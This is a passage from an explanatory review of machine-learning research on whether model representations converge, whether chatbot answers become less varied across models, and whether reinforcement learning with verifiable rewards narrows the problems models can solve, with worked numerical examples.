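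Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons why larger models can look more alike than they are. Some measures of similarity rise with the number of directions in a representation, even for unrelated data. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models offer more pairs to choose from. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, recomputed the score each time, and took a threshold τ that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

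corrected = max( (observed − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, and a large one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.52. Both corrected scores are 0.17, so the rise in the raw score, which looked like convergence, was an effect of size.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One global measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the pairwise similarities in one model with those in the other. After the correction, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability dropped from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and ability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models' representations are becoming more alike in which items are close together, but not in how far apart the items are.

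Even this agreement is fairly coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the overlap between an item's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and in a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest match to a picture of a car may just be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model's nearest match is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. Vision models still agreed well with each other in the large collections, as did language models. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer align more closely with vision models as their scores on reasoning tests improve.

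Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that both critiques partly reflect the choice of measure. An item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a set of 15 million than in a set of a thousand, so the larger test measures a finer kind of agreement. They also found that correcting for the choice of the best layers can remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, corrected CKA still rose with language model size. The evidence for agreement about broad categories is therefore solid, but whether the whole geometry converges remains open.

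Some of the similarity doesn't come from learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random parameters had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 after training. These scores lack the correction that Gröger and colleagues recommend, so their exact size means little, but they show that similar architecture alone can make representations look alike.

### The world or the shared data

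How convergence bears on the original claim depends on what the models are converging on. If it is the structure of the world, a better fit should make them less dependent on the quirks of any one dataset. But if the models are converging on the structure of data they share, a better fit could tie them all to the same framing, which would be harder to notice because they agree.

Huh and colleagues give a mathematical argument for the first possibility. In their idealised world, each event produces exactly one observation of each kind, such as one picture and one caption. A common type of training, which teaches a model to tell pairs that occur together from random pairs, then leads to a representation in which the similarity of two observations a and b is, up to a constant,

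K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / ( P(a) · P(b) ) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur close together in time. Pictures and captions have the same probabilities as the events behind them, so both models learn the same similarities.

Suppose rain and open umbrellas each appear in 10% of moments and appear together in 4%. The ratio inside the logarithm is 0.04 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 4. Now suppose people record umbrellas only when it is raining, so umbrellas used as sunshades never enter the data. Umbrellas then appear in 4% of recorded moments, always with rain, and the ratio is 0.04 / (0.1 × 0.04) = 10. If photographers and writers share this habit, a vision model and a language model will learn the same exaggerated link and agree perfectly. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof requires observations that lose no information. They also expect larger models to reflect the biases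 in their data more accurately, but not to remove those biases.

Real data usually contain both kinds of structure. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) examines why language models arrange the months in a circle. It finds that how often two months appear together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and proves that this pattern produces a circle in simple models of word meaning. The circle remains even when every sentence that mentions two months is removed, because the time of year also affects many other words. The model learns about real seasons from what people write, so if most of the text comes from the northern hemisphere, it will place December close to snow, which is wrong for Sydney.

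Comparing models that share no training data would help separate the two explanations, but *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that today's large models can't be completely independent. Comparing a vision model with a language model comes closer, since pictures and text overlap little, although the same people may have chosen what to photograph and what to describe.

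*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some took chemical structures written as text as input and others took the positions of atoms, yet they represented small molecules in similar ways. On materials like those in their training data, the best models agreed closely, while weaker ones each differed in their own way. This is what one would expect if they were all learning the same physics.

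Nearly all the models, however, produced representations with little information for molecules very unlike their training data. By a global measure, the models agreed even more on these molecules than on familiar materials, so agreement alone is poor evidence that models are right. When Edamadaka and colleagues arranged the models in a family tree by similarity, training data influenced the groups more than architecture did.

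*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the same distinction in four language models. Three represented words on related topics similarly, but only one did so reliably for synonyms with little surface resemblance. Words on one topic often appear together in text, so this points towards shared data as the explanation, though the study doesn't settle the question.

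A cleaner experiment would use a simulated world whose structure the researchers know. They could record it in two ways, each with a different bias, and train models of increasing size on each set of records. The larger models would be converging on the world if they came to agree with the simulation and with each other across both sets of records, but on the data if they agreed only with models trained on the same records.

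### When compression is abstraction

The months also show how a smaller range can hold more knowledge. Suppose a model places all twelve months at equal distances from each other, as neural collapse does with classes. The effective rank around their centre is eleven, and nothing in the arrangement shows that May comes after April. If the months lie on a perfect circle instead, the effective rank is two, but neighbouring months are next to each other, and a turn of 150 degrees moves any month forward by five. Karkada and colleagues found that real models add smaller ripples to the circle. This compression is abstraction, because the model has replaced twelve unrelated facts with one rule that connects them.

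The circular arrangement does lose some flexibility. In eleven dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any group of months from the rest, just as a line can separate any corner of a triangle from the other two. On the circle, no straight line separates the seven months with 31 days from the other five, so a model with only the circle would need extra processing to learn that grouping. A model with the eleven-dimensional arrangement could learn it easily, but would have to learn the order of the months separately.

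Effective rank can drop sharply while a model keeps detailed information, because the measure gives little weight to directions with little spread, and those directions may still carry important information. When Li and colleagues removed the ten directions with the most spread from the last layer of OLMo 2 7B, its accuracy on a set of science questions fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 15.5%. A layer loses the distinction along a direction altogether only when the spread along it reaches zero, as in complete neural collapse.

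## Whether models' answers become more alike

A network can represent a distinction without ever using it in its answers, so researchers measure the variety of a model's answers separately. They mostly use open-ended requests, because when a question has one right answer, less variety may just mean fewer mistakes. A request for a metaphor about time has many good answers, and a model that always gives the same one leaves out others the user might have wanted.

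### Variety within a model and between models

One model may give much the same answer each time someone asks, and different models may give much the same answer as each other. Suppose one model always compares time to a river and another always compares it to a thief. Neither model's answers vary, but someone who asks both gets two ideas. If each model instead picked the river or the thief at random with equal probability, each model's answers would vary more, but asking the second model would be no better than asking the first one again.

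To measure both kinds of variety, researchers use an embedding model, the kind of program that Jang and colleagues used to compare a model's reasoning with old solutions. The cosine for two texts is close to 1 when they are nearly the same and close to 0 when they have little in common. If a model answers one request n times, and z₁ to zₙ are the lists of numbers for its answers, the similarity within the model is the average over all pairs of answers:

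within = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Fifty answers from one model make 1,225 pairs. The similarity between two models is the average similarity of pairs with one answer from each model. With fifty answers per model, there are 2,500 such pairs.

Both kinds matter when many people use the same few models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, who found that help from a model could improve people's individual stories but made them more alike.

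### The Artificial Hivemind

The largest early study, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had typed into a chatbot and used 100 of them in its main experiment. It tested more than 70 models, 25 of which it describes in detail, and had each model answer each request 50 times. The models picked each word at random according to its probability, leaving out only the least likely words.

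Jiang and colleagues averaged the similarity of the 50 answers each model gave to each request. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, whereas answers to unrelated requests had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. They also tried min-p, a sampling method its inventors proposed for increasing variety, at a much more random setting, and 61% of the pairs were still above 0.8.

Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models from the Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

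In another test, they pooled the 25 models' 1,250 answers to each request and picked out the 50 that were most alike. On average, those 50 answers came from about eight models. If every model had its own distinctive way of answering, they would all have come from one.

In the best-known result, Jiang and colleagues plotted the models' metaphors for time in two dimensions and reported two main clusters, a large one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver. They warn that combining several models may add less variety than people expect. They suggest that the models may have shared training data or learned from each other's output, but they did not establish a cause.

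### How alike two different ideas can look

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. Almost any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than answers to unrelated requests, which differ in topic, vocabulary and format. The paper proposes comparing answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor.

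Jiang and colleagues had shared the answers from 43 of their models, which let Schaeffer and colleagues make this comparison on the original data. They sorted the answers by idea in two ways. An algorithm grouped the answers to 50 requests by their embeddings, and a language model, Claude Fable 5, labelled the main idea in each answer to 15 requests. Pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second. The table compares these pairs with those in the original min-p test, which may or may not share an idea.

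| Pairs of answers to the same request | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, in the original min-p test | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, separated by embeddings | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, separated by a language model | 54% | 20% |

So two answers can pass the 0.8 threshold while expressing different ideas, and much of the similarity in the original study comes from answering the same request. But the original pairs still passed the threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this remaining effect is real. It is harder to judge how much of this effect is a problem, because people also repeat each other's ideas. Their comparison shows how similar answers would be if no two shared an idea, which is more variety than any group of people would produce.

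Average similarity also doesn't show what kind of variety is missing. Suppose two answers with the same idea have a similarity of 0.85, and two with different ideas 0.70. If 80% of a model's answers use the river and each of the rest uses a different idea, 64% of pairs share an idea and the average is about 0.80. A model that always uses the river but varies its wording a little more could also average 0.80.

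Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors for time from 15 models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, followed by a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers contained several metaphors.) There were also many rarer comparisons, such as a glacier, a candle and a calligrapher. In the original answers, the river's share was 90.2% and the weaver's was 3.3%.

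This corrects the description of two clusters, but most answers still share one idea. Much of the long tail came from 132 answers that listed several metaphors. Of the 617 answers that settled on one, 85.1% compared time to a river. The effective number of comparisons, calculated with the same formula as effective rank, was only 1.86. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so it makes models look more alike than most topics would.

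The count of eight models also needs a comparison. If all 25 models answered identically, 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 of them. If the models were completely distinct, the expected count would be one. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody has worked out what number a varied group of writers would produce.

The two groups also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues concluded from the min-p result that developers need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that there was never good evidence for min-p, and that one can conclude little about other methods from its failure. They tested five rewordings of the request. One of these, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, raised the effective rank of the pooled answers from 44 to 120 on average across the topics.

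Effective rank can rise because the wording is more varied, even if the ideas are the same. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the labelling model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance, and the share of answers the model could not classify roughly doubled. Schaeffer and colleagues did not check whether the new answers were good. Their results show that a user can make a model's answers less predictable, but it is unclear how many new ideas the user gets.

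Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, going back to Heraclitus. A model that uses it constantly may have lost variety, or it may be reproducing what people write. The only way to tell is to compare its answers with human answers to the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but discarded what they got because they suspected that language models had written most of it.

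### Comparing models with people in thirteen languages

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) did have human answers, which came from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote to help train chatbots. For each of 13 languages, they picked 30 requests with about three human answers each. They then had 23 models answer every request 50 times. The models ranged from 270 million to 235 billion parameters, and all were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them.

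| Authors of the two answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model, asked twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between different models and different people. Similarity was 0.750 between models and 0.657 between people. Two people who answer the same request also share its topic and language, so these can't explain the gap of 0.093. Models were more alike than people in 12 of the 13 languages, all except Basque, where people were more alike.

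The larger gap, 0.200, compares one model asked repeatedly with several different people. A person can't give a fresh answer to the same question fifty times, so this comparison can't separate differences between authors from differences between one author's attempts. Davey and colleagues defend it on practical grounds, since most people hear from many other people but may consult only one model.

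They also measured similarity without any embedding model. For each answer they listed every sequence of four characters, and for each pair of answers they divided the number of sequences in both lists by the number in either:

overlap = |Gᵢ ∩ Gⱼ| / |Gᵢ ∪ Gⱼ|

Overlap can be measured as the share of distinct four-letter sequences that two texts have in common. "River" and "rivers" share "rive" and "iver", and only "rivers" contains "vers", so their overlap is 2/3. Two answers from the same model had an average overlap of 0.275, compared with 0.133 for two answers from different people. This measure does not use embeddings, so the gap is not an artifact of them.

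Models wrote about four times as much as people, which could make their answers look more alike. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to its first 500 characters, the gap in overlap hardly changed. But the cut shortened 80% of the models' answers and only 38% of the human ones. They were therefore often comparing the opening of a model's answer with a person's whole answer, and models' openings may be especially predictable.

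This baseline addresses much of the critique, but it doesn't show that models have fewer ideas than people. Davey and colleagues did not label the ideas in the answers, so some of the gap may come from a shared chatbot style. Five of the models also wrote out their reasoning before they answered, and the embeddings included that text. Some requests may also have had a clearly best answer. If two models both gave it while two volunteers gave different, weaker answers, the models would look less varied only because they answered better.

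### More competent models and less varied answers

The result closest to the original claim comes from comparing models by their competence in each language. Davey and colleagues measured competence by having 21 of the models translate 1,012 sentences from English into 12 other languages and scoring the results against human translations. They then estimated how the gap between models and people changed with competence. They controlled for the average level of each model and language, the amount of text each language has on Wikipedia, and how efficiently each model splits that language into tokens.

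An increase of one standard deviation in competence was associated with a gap about 0.04 wider, and this result was nearly the same with three different embedding models. The effect is moderate, since the average gap was 0.20. None of the other factors reliably predicted the gap.

Among models translating into the same language, such as Polish, those that translate better tend to have larger gaps. The relationship disappears when the results are averaged by language. Languages that models translate into well on average do not have noticeably larger gaps than languages they translate into badly.

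Part of the association may be an artefact of very weak models. In Japanese and Basque, the two smallest Gemma models often produced incoherent strings of characters, which count as variety when measured with embeddings. Davey and colleagues removed the 22 combinations of model and language in which less than 80% of the output was in the right language, and the association remained. This check would miss a model that writes nonsense in real Polish words. When they instead controlled for the share of output in the right language, the effect of competence fell by about a third.

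The study is also observational. Davey and colleagues did not train a model to be more competent and test whether its answers became more alike, and they do not claim that competence causes the loss of variety. A model with more training text in a language has probably also had more post-training in it. Davey and colleagues speculate that the OLMo 2 and Mistral models gave more varied answers because their developers steered them less heavily. If so, preference training could make a competent model's answers less varied even if fitting the language well had no such effect.

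### Why fitting text should preserve variety

If models' answers become more alike, there is a mathematical reason to look beyond fit for the cause. Suppose that six in ten people compare time to a river and four in ten to a thief. A model that gives these comparisons probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average loss of 0.97 bits at the point where they differ. A model that gives the river 0.9 and the thief 0.1 has an average loss of 1.42 bits, so it fits the data worse. A model with the lowest possible loss would be as varied as the people who wrote its data, because it would imitate each of them in the right proportion.

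Instruction tuning uses the same loss on a smaller set of texts, so it should not systematically reduce variety either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* supports this. It found that tuned models can be less or more varied than the texts they imitate, depending on the model and the dataset, and that tuning can bring a model's variety closer to that of the texts, whether it started too low or too high. But if another language model wrote the instruction data, a tuned model can match those data perfectly and still be less varied than people.

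Preference training has a different objective, and researchers suspected early that it made models' answers more alike. According to *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained on human feedback gave less varied answers than models with only instruction tuning. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review, lists low variety as a known property of models trained on human feedback. It adds that base models often assign well-calibrated probabilities, and that preference training can distort them in favour of answers that were already likely. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still treats the problem as open and describes several attempts to fix it.

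To see how this can happen, consider the usual form of preference training, which seeks a high reward but penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. The ideal result of this trade-off gives each answer y the probability

new(y) ∝ old(y) · exp( r(y) / β )

where old(y) is its probability before preference training, r(y) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. If two answers have the same reward, their relative shares stay the same. In theory, then, preference training removes bad answers and leaves the variety among equally good ones untouched.

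In practice, the rewards for equally good answers may differ. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with reward models' scores. The scores matched the ratings less closely for answers that people rated about equally. Some of this drop is expected, because a narrower range of ratings would weaken the match even if the reward models were equally accurate on all answers. But small errors in the rewards can have large effects. If β is 0.1 and one of two equally good answers accidentally gets a reward 0.5 higher, training multiplies its probability relative to the other's by e⁵, or about 150.

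### Raters who prefer typical text

Accidental errors would favour different answers in different models, so they cannot easily explain why models agree with each other. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed a cause that could explain this agreement. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, they found that raters tend to prefer text to which a base model assigns high probability, even between answers matched for correctness. They call this typicality bias. A reward model that predicted the raters' preferences perfectly would reproduce the bias, and collecting more ratings would not remove it.

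Suppose the reward is the true quality q(y) plus a bonus for typical text, α · log old(y). Putting this into the formula gives

new(y) ∝ old(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp( q(y) / β )

so the bias raises each old probability to a power greater than 1, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. Imagine a model that compares time to a river with probability 0.5, to a thief with 0.3 and to a weaver with 0.2, all equally good. If α is three times β, the power is 4, and the probabilities become 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02.

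Two models that both start with these probabilities give the same comparison 38% of the time before preference training and 76% of the time after it. If the second model instead started with the river at 0.3 and the thief at 0.5, agreement would fall from 34% to 19%. In this example, typicality bias always reduces variety within a model, but it makes the two models more alike only if the same comparison was already the most likely in both, which is probably often the case for base models trained on similar text.

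The explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has shown how much of the similarity it accounts for. Even among answers matched for correctness, the typical ones may have been clearer or easier to read, which would be a good reason to prefer them. A direct test would give the same open-ended requests to a group of people, a base model, and copies of that model saved after each stage of post-training, such as those of Olmo 3. Jiang and colleagues plan to extend their study to base models for a similar reason.

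Changing the request can reveal whether a model still has the missing ideas. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking for several answers with a probability for each, then picking one at random with those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee. The method requires no further training, so any variety it adds must come from the model as it already is.

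The probabilities may contribute little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for all the answers at once. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers when asked for a plain list and 87% when asked for probabilities as well. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters covered 92% and 94%, respectively. Both models could therefore produce a wide range of answers to these questions, but most of that range doesn't appear when a user asks for only one answer, such as a single metaphor.

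## Whether reinforcement learning narrows the set of solvable problems

A model whose answers to mathematics problems have become less varied may have lost the ability to solve some of them. Several research groups have found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve fairly often, but less able to solve some that they could solve only rarely. Rare successes matter because some programs ask a language model for hundreds of attempts at a hard problem and keep any that pass a check, so a model that succeeds once in fifty attempts is still useful.

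### From a group of attempts to an update

Most of the experiments below use a form of RLVR called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each training problem, the model writes a group of answers, often eight, picking every token at random according to its probabilities. A program compares each final answer with the known solution and gives it a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. GRPO then converts each reward rᵢ into an advantage:

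Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Here r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of its rewards. Training makes every token more likely in answers that scored above the average and less likely in answers that scored below it, with a limit on how far one update can go. The model then writes new answers, and the process repeats.

If one answer in eight is correct, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65, and each wrong one gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every reward equals the average and the problem contributes nothing to the update. A problem the model rarely solves therefore has little direct effect on training until the model happens to produce a correct answer.

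### One attempt or 256

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. The probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and researchers average this over all the problems in a test. They don't know p, so they collect N answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate

estimate = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from N. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong answers. With 2 correct answers among 256, the estimate of pass@16 is 0.121. Using 2/256 as p in the first formula would give 0.118, and estimates made that way are too low on average. When k equals N, the estimate is 1 if there is a single correct answer and 0 if there is none, so one lucky attempt can decide whether a problem counts as solved.

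On a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves the first with probability 0.30 and the second with probability 0.02. After RLVR, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.

| Attempts (k) | Average pass@k, base model | Average pass@k, trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

The trained model scores almost three times as high as the base model with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at seven. If the trained model solved the second problem once in a thousand attempts instead of never, its average pass@256 would be 0.61, and a user could recover the solution with a few thousand attempts. When researchers call a problem unsolvable, they mean that the model did not solve it in the number of attempts they made.

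### Base models overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They tested base models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, alongside versions that other researchers had trained with RLVR on mathematics. The six sets of test problems ranged from school arithmetic to the AIME, a hard American competition for secondary-school students. The base models received the same plain instructions as the trained ones, with no worked examples.

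The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every set with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate problems in mathematics and science, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts. Another trained model was nearly 30% ahead of its base on the AIME with one attempt but fell behind as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming and in questions about images, although the models in those comparisons had undergone instruction tuning before RLVR.

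Yue and colleagues also measured the probability that the base models assigned to the trained models' solutions, and concluded that the base models could already have produced them. On this reading, RLVR makes a model more likely to produce solutions already within its reach, but adds no fundamentally new ones. Six RLVR algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, did enable models to solve problems beyond their base model's range. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and suggest that longer training or practice in interactive environments might extend that range.

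Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives the model no text to fit, so this narrowing of the set of solvable problems comes from optimisation pressure and not from a lower loss. The narrowing appeared at every model size tested.

### Lucky guesses

Guessing may raise scores when k is large. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would solve 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. A base model whose bad reasoning ends in many different numbers could benefit in the same way. RLVR might then lower pass@k just by removing the bad reasoning, without losing any good reasoning.

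Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved in under 5% of its attempts. In the school arithmetic set, the base model solved 25 such problems, and at least one solution was sound for 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25, with sound reasoning for 23. On the AIME, the base model had sound reasoning for five problems, not counting one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four.

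These checks suggest that most of the base model's rare successes were real, but they cover few problems, and the difference on the AIME is only one problem. The programming results are stronger evidence, because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess. A better measure for mathematics would count an attempt only if its answer was correct and its reasoning valid, for values of k up to the largest tested, but this would require a reliable way to grade many thousands of solutions.

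### How a rare solution can disappear

In theory, RLVR should not make any solvable problem harder. The formula given earlier for the ideal result of preference training also applies here, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. It multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so a correct answer that started with a probability of 0.02 should become more likely. If it disappears, the cause must be how training approaches this ideal.

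Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the loss of solvable problems to small groups of answers. When a model solves a problem with probability 0.02, about 85% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and the problem contributes nothing to those updates. Meanwhile, updates on other problems change the same parameters and favour methods that work there, which can make the rare solution less likely even if training never rewards a wrong answer. If its probability falls to 0.002 before training has rewarded it, about 98% of groups will miss it.

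Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated part of this process. Their toy model chose among 300 possible responses, including two types of correct solution with equal rewards. Even when the two types started equally likely, chance differences between groups grew until one type dominated. In 832 of 900 runs with various settings, one type became so rare that a group contained less than one example of it on average. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered within the next 200 updates. The toy model could still solve its one problem with the other type of solution, so the simulation shows how a method can disappear, but not that losing it makes a problem unsolvable.

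Zhou looked for lost problems in a real model by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition mathematics three times. The model's average pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while its pass@256 barely changed, from 69.1% to 68.3%. Zhou then separated out the boundary problems, which the base model solved in less than 10% of attempts but had at least a 40% chance of solving within 256. On these, pass@256 fell by 39 points. On an easier test, training raised the share of problems solved with one attempt from 34.5% to 74.1%, and the share solved within 256 attempts from 96.2% to 97.2%.

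The direction of this result fits the explanation, but its size is uncertain. Zhou reports an average of 654 lost boundary problems per run in one set of results but only 201 lost problems of all kinds in another, and does not reconcile the two.

### Practising on problems already solved

Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, put more of the blame on unnecessary practice. If a model gets one answer in eight right, its true success rate is probably high enough that 256 attempts are almost certain to include a correct one. At a rate of exactly 1/8, the chance of failing every time is about 10⁻¹⁵. More training on that problem can make the model more reliable at a single attempt, but it can't raise pass@256, and it may push out rare solutions to other problems. (This is a different phenomenon from the catastrophic overtraining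 in pretraining described earlier.)

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the same set of about 7,500 problems twenty times. The share of problems on which it got at least seven of eight answers right rose from 16% to 64%, so most of the practice was on problems it had nearly mastered. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, its success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while its pass@1 on new problems of the same kind stayed at about 72%. On two harder sets, pass@1 went from 37.3% to 37.7%, and pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

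Of the reinforcement learning results, those from these later passes come closest to supporting the original claim that fitting the training data better makes a system more rigid. The model kept improving on its training problems, but its single-attempt success rate on new problems barely rose, and it solved fewer of them when given many attempts.

Average pass@256 can fall even when a model learns to solve some new problems, so Yuan and colleagues tracked individual problems. Of 976 problems outside the training set, the base model had failed 265 in all 256 attempts and solved the other 711 at least once. At the end of training, the model solved 38 of the 265 but failed 152 of the 711.

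Some of these changes must be luck. A problem with a true success rate of 0.4% has about a one-in-three chance of producing no correct answer in 256 attempts, so it can appear unsolvable in one test and solvable in the next. Yuan and colleagues calculated that if a problem's success rate had not changed and it had five correct answers across the two tests, all five would fall in the later test only about 3% of the time. Only three of the 38 newly solved problems had five or more correct answers, while 32 of the 152 lost problems had at least five in the earlier test. The losses in this run are therefore well supported, but the evidence for lasting gains is much weaker. Some problems also became solvable early in training and were lost again later, which would fit the idea that further training erased new abilities as well as old ones.

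*ProRL*, a 2025 paper from NVIDIA, makes the stronger claim that reinforcement learning can expand the set of problems a model can solve if training lasts long enough and covers varied tasks. Yuan and colleagues instead saw a decline with longer training, but they trained their model repeatedly on the same mathematics problems. Longer training and more varied problems may have opposite effects, and an experiment would need to vary them separately to test this.

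Yuan and colleagues also warn that pass@1 can exaggerate what a model has learned. Graders often require the final answer in a set format, so a base model may be marked wrong even when its answer is right. When Yuan and colleagues relaxed the rule about where the answer had to appear, the base model's scores rose on every test. Part of the early improvement from RLVR therefore comes from learning to format answers rather than from getting better at mathematics.

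### Policy entropy

Many researchers describe the narrowing as a collapse of policy entropy. "Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for a model's way of choosing its next action, which for a language model is the next token. The policy's entropy H is the same quantity that appears in the formula for effective rank, here calculated from the probabilities pₐ of the possible tokens. It is zero when one token is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, give an approximate rule for how a small update changes it in a simplified model:

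ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log pₐ, pₐAₐ)

Here η is the size of the update, Aₐ is the advantage of token a, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Entropy falls if the tokens that were already likely also lead to above-average rewards, as they usually do once a model gets most problems right.

Ba and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic with GRPO. Its entropy on a separate set of science questions dropped substantially, and in that run its pass@16 and pass@32 on those questions ended below the base model's.

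But entropy alone doesn't determine whether a model will find a correct answer. A model that chooses equally often among eight wrong methods has an entropy of 3 bits and will never solve the problem. A model that uses one wrong method 98% of the time and the right one 2% of the time has an entropy of only 0.14 bits, but it has a 99% chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts. A fall in entropy can also be an improvement, as when a model settles on a correct method for an easy problem.

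Li, Galhotra and Cardie tested an existing training method that rewards variety among correct answers. When they used it on a 500-million-parameter model, 99% of the equations in the model's answers were different from each other, compared with 51% for the base model, but average pass@8 fell from 44.2% to 18.9%. The method caused no such drop in a model three times the size.

### Remedies as tests of the cause

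If unnecessary practice causes the loss, removing it should restore coverage. Yuan and colleagues tested this by updating the model only on problems where all eight of its answers were wrong. GRPO gets no training signal from these problems, so they gave each wrong answer a fixed negative reward, which makes that answer less likely and others more likely. On the harder tests, pass@256 rose above the base model's. When they updated only on problems the model already solved at least some of the time, pass@256 fell, and it tended to fall further the more reliably the model solved them.

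This is good evidence that the choice of training problems matters, though "all eight wrong" is only a rough guide to which problems the model can't solve. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts will get all eight wrong about two-thirds of the time.

Yuan and colleagues then developed a method that gives the most weight to problems the model rarely or never solves and skips those it solves in at least four of eight attempts. On two of the harder tests, ordinary training lowered pass@256 by 8.5 and 9.8 points, while the new method kept it level with the base model's. On the 2025 AIME, the new method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of only three problems out of thirty. The method prevented losses, but the evidence that it expanded the model's range is weak. Yuan and colleagues also ran each method only once.

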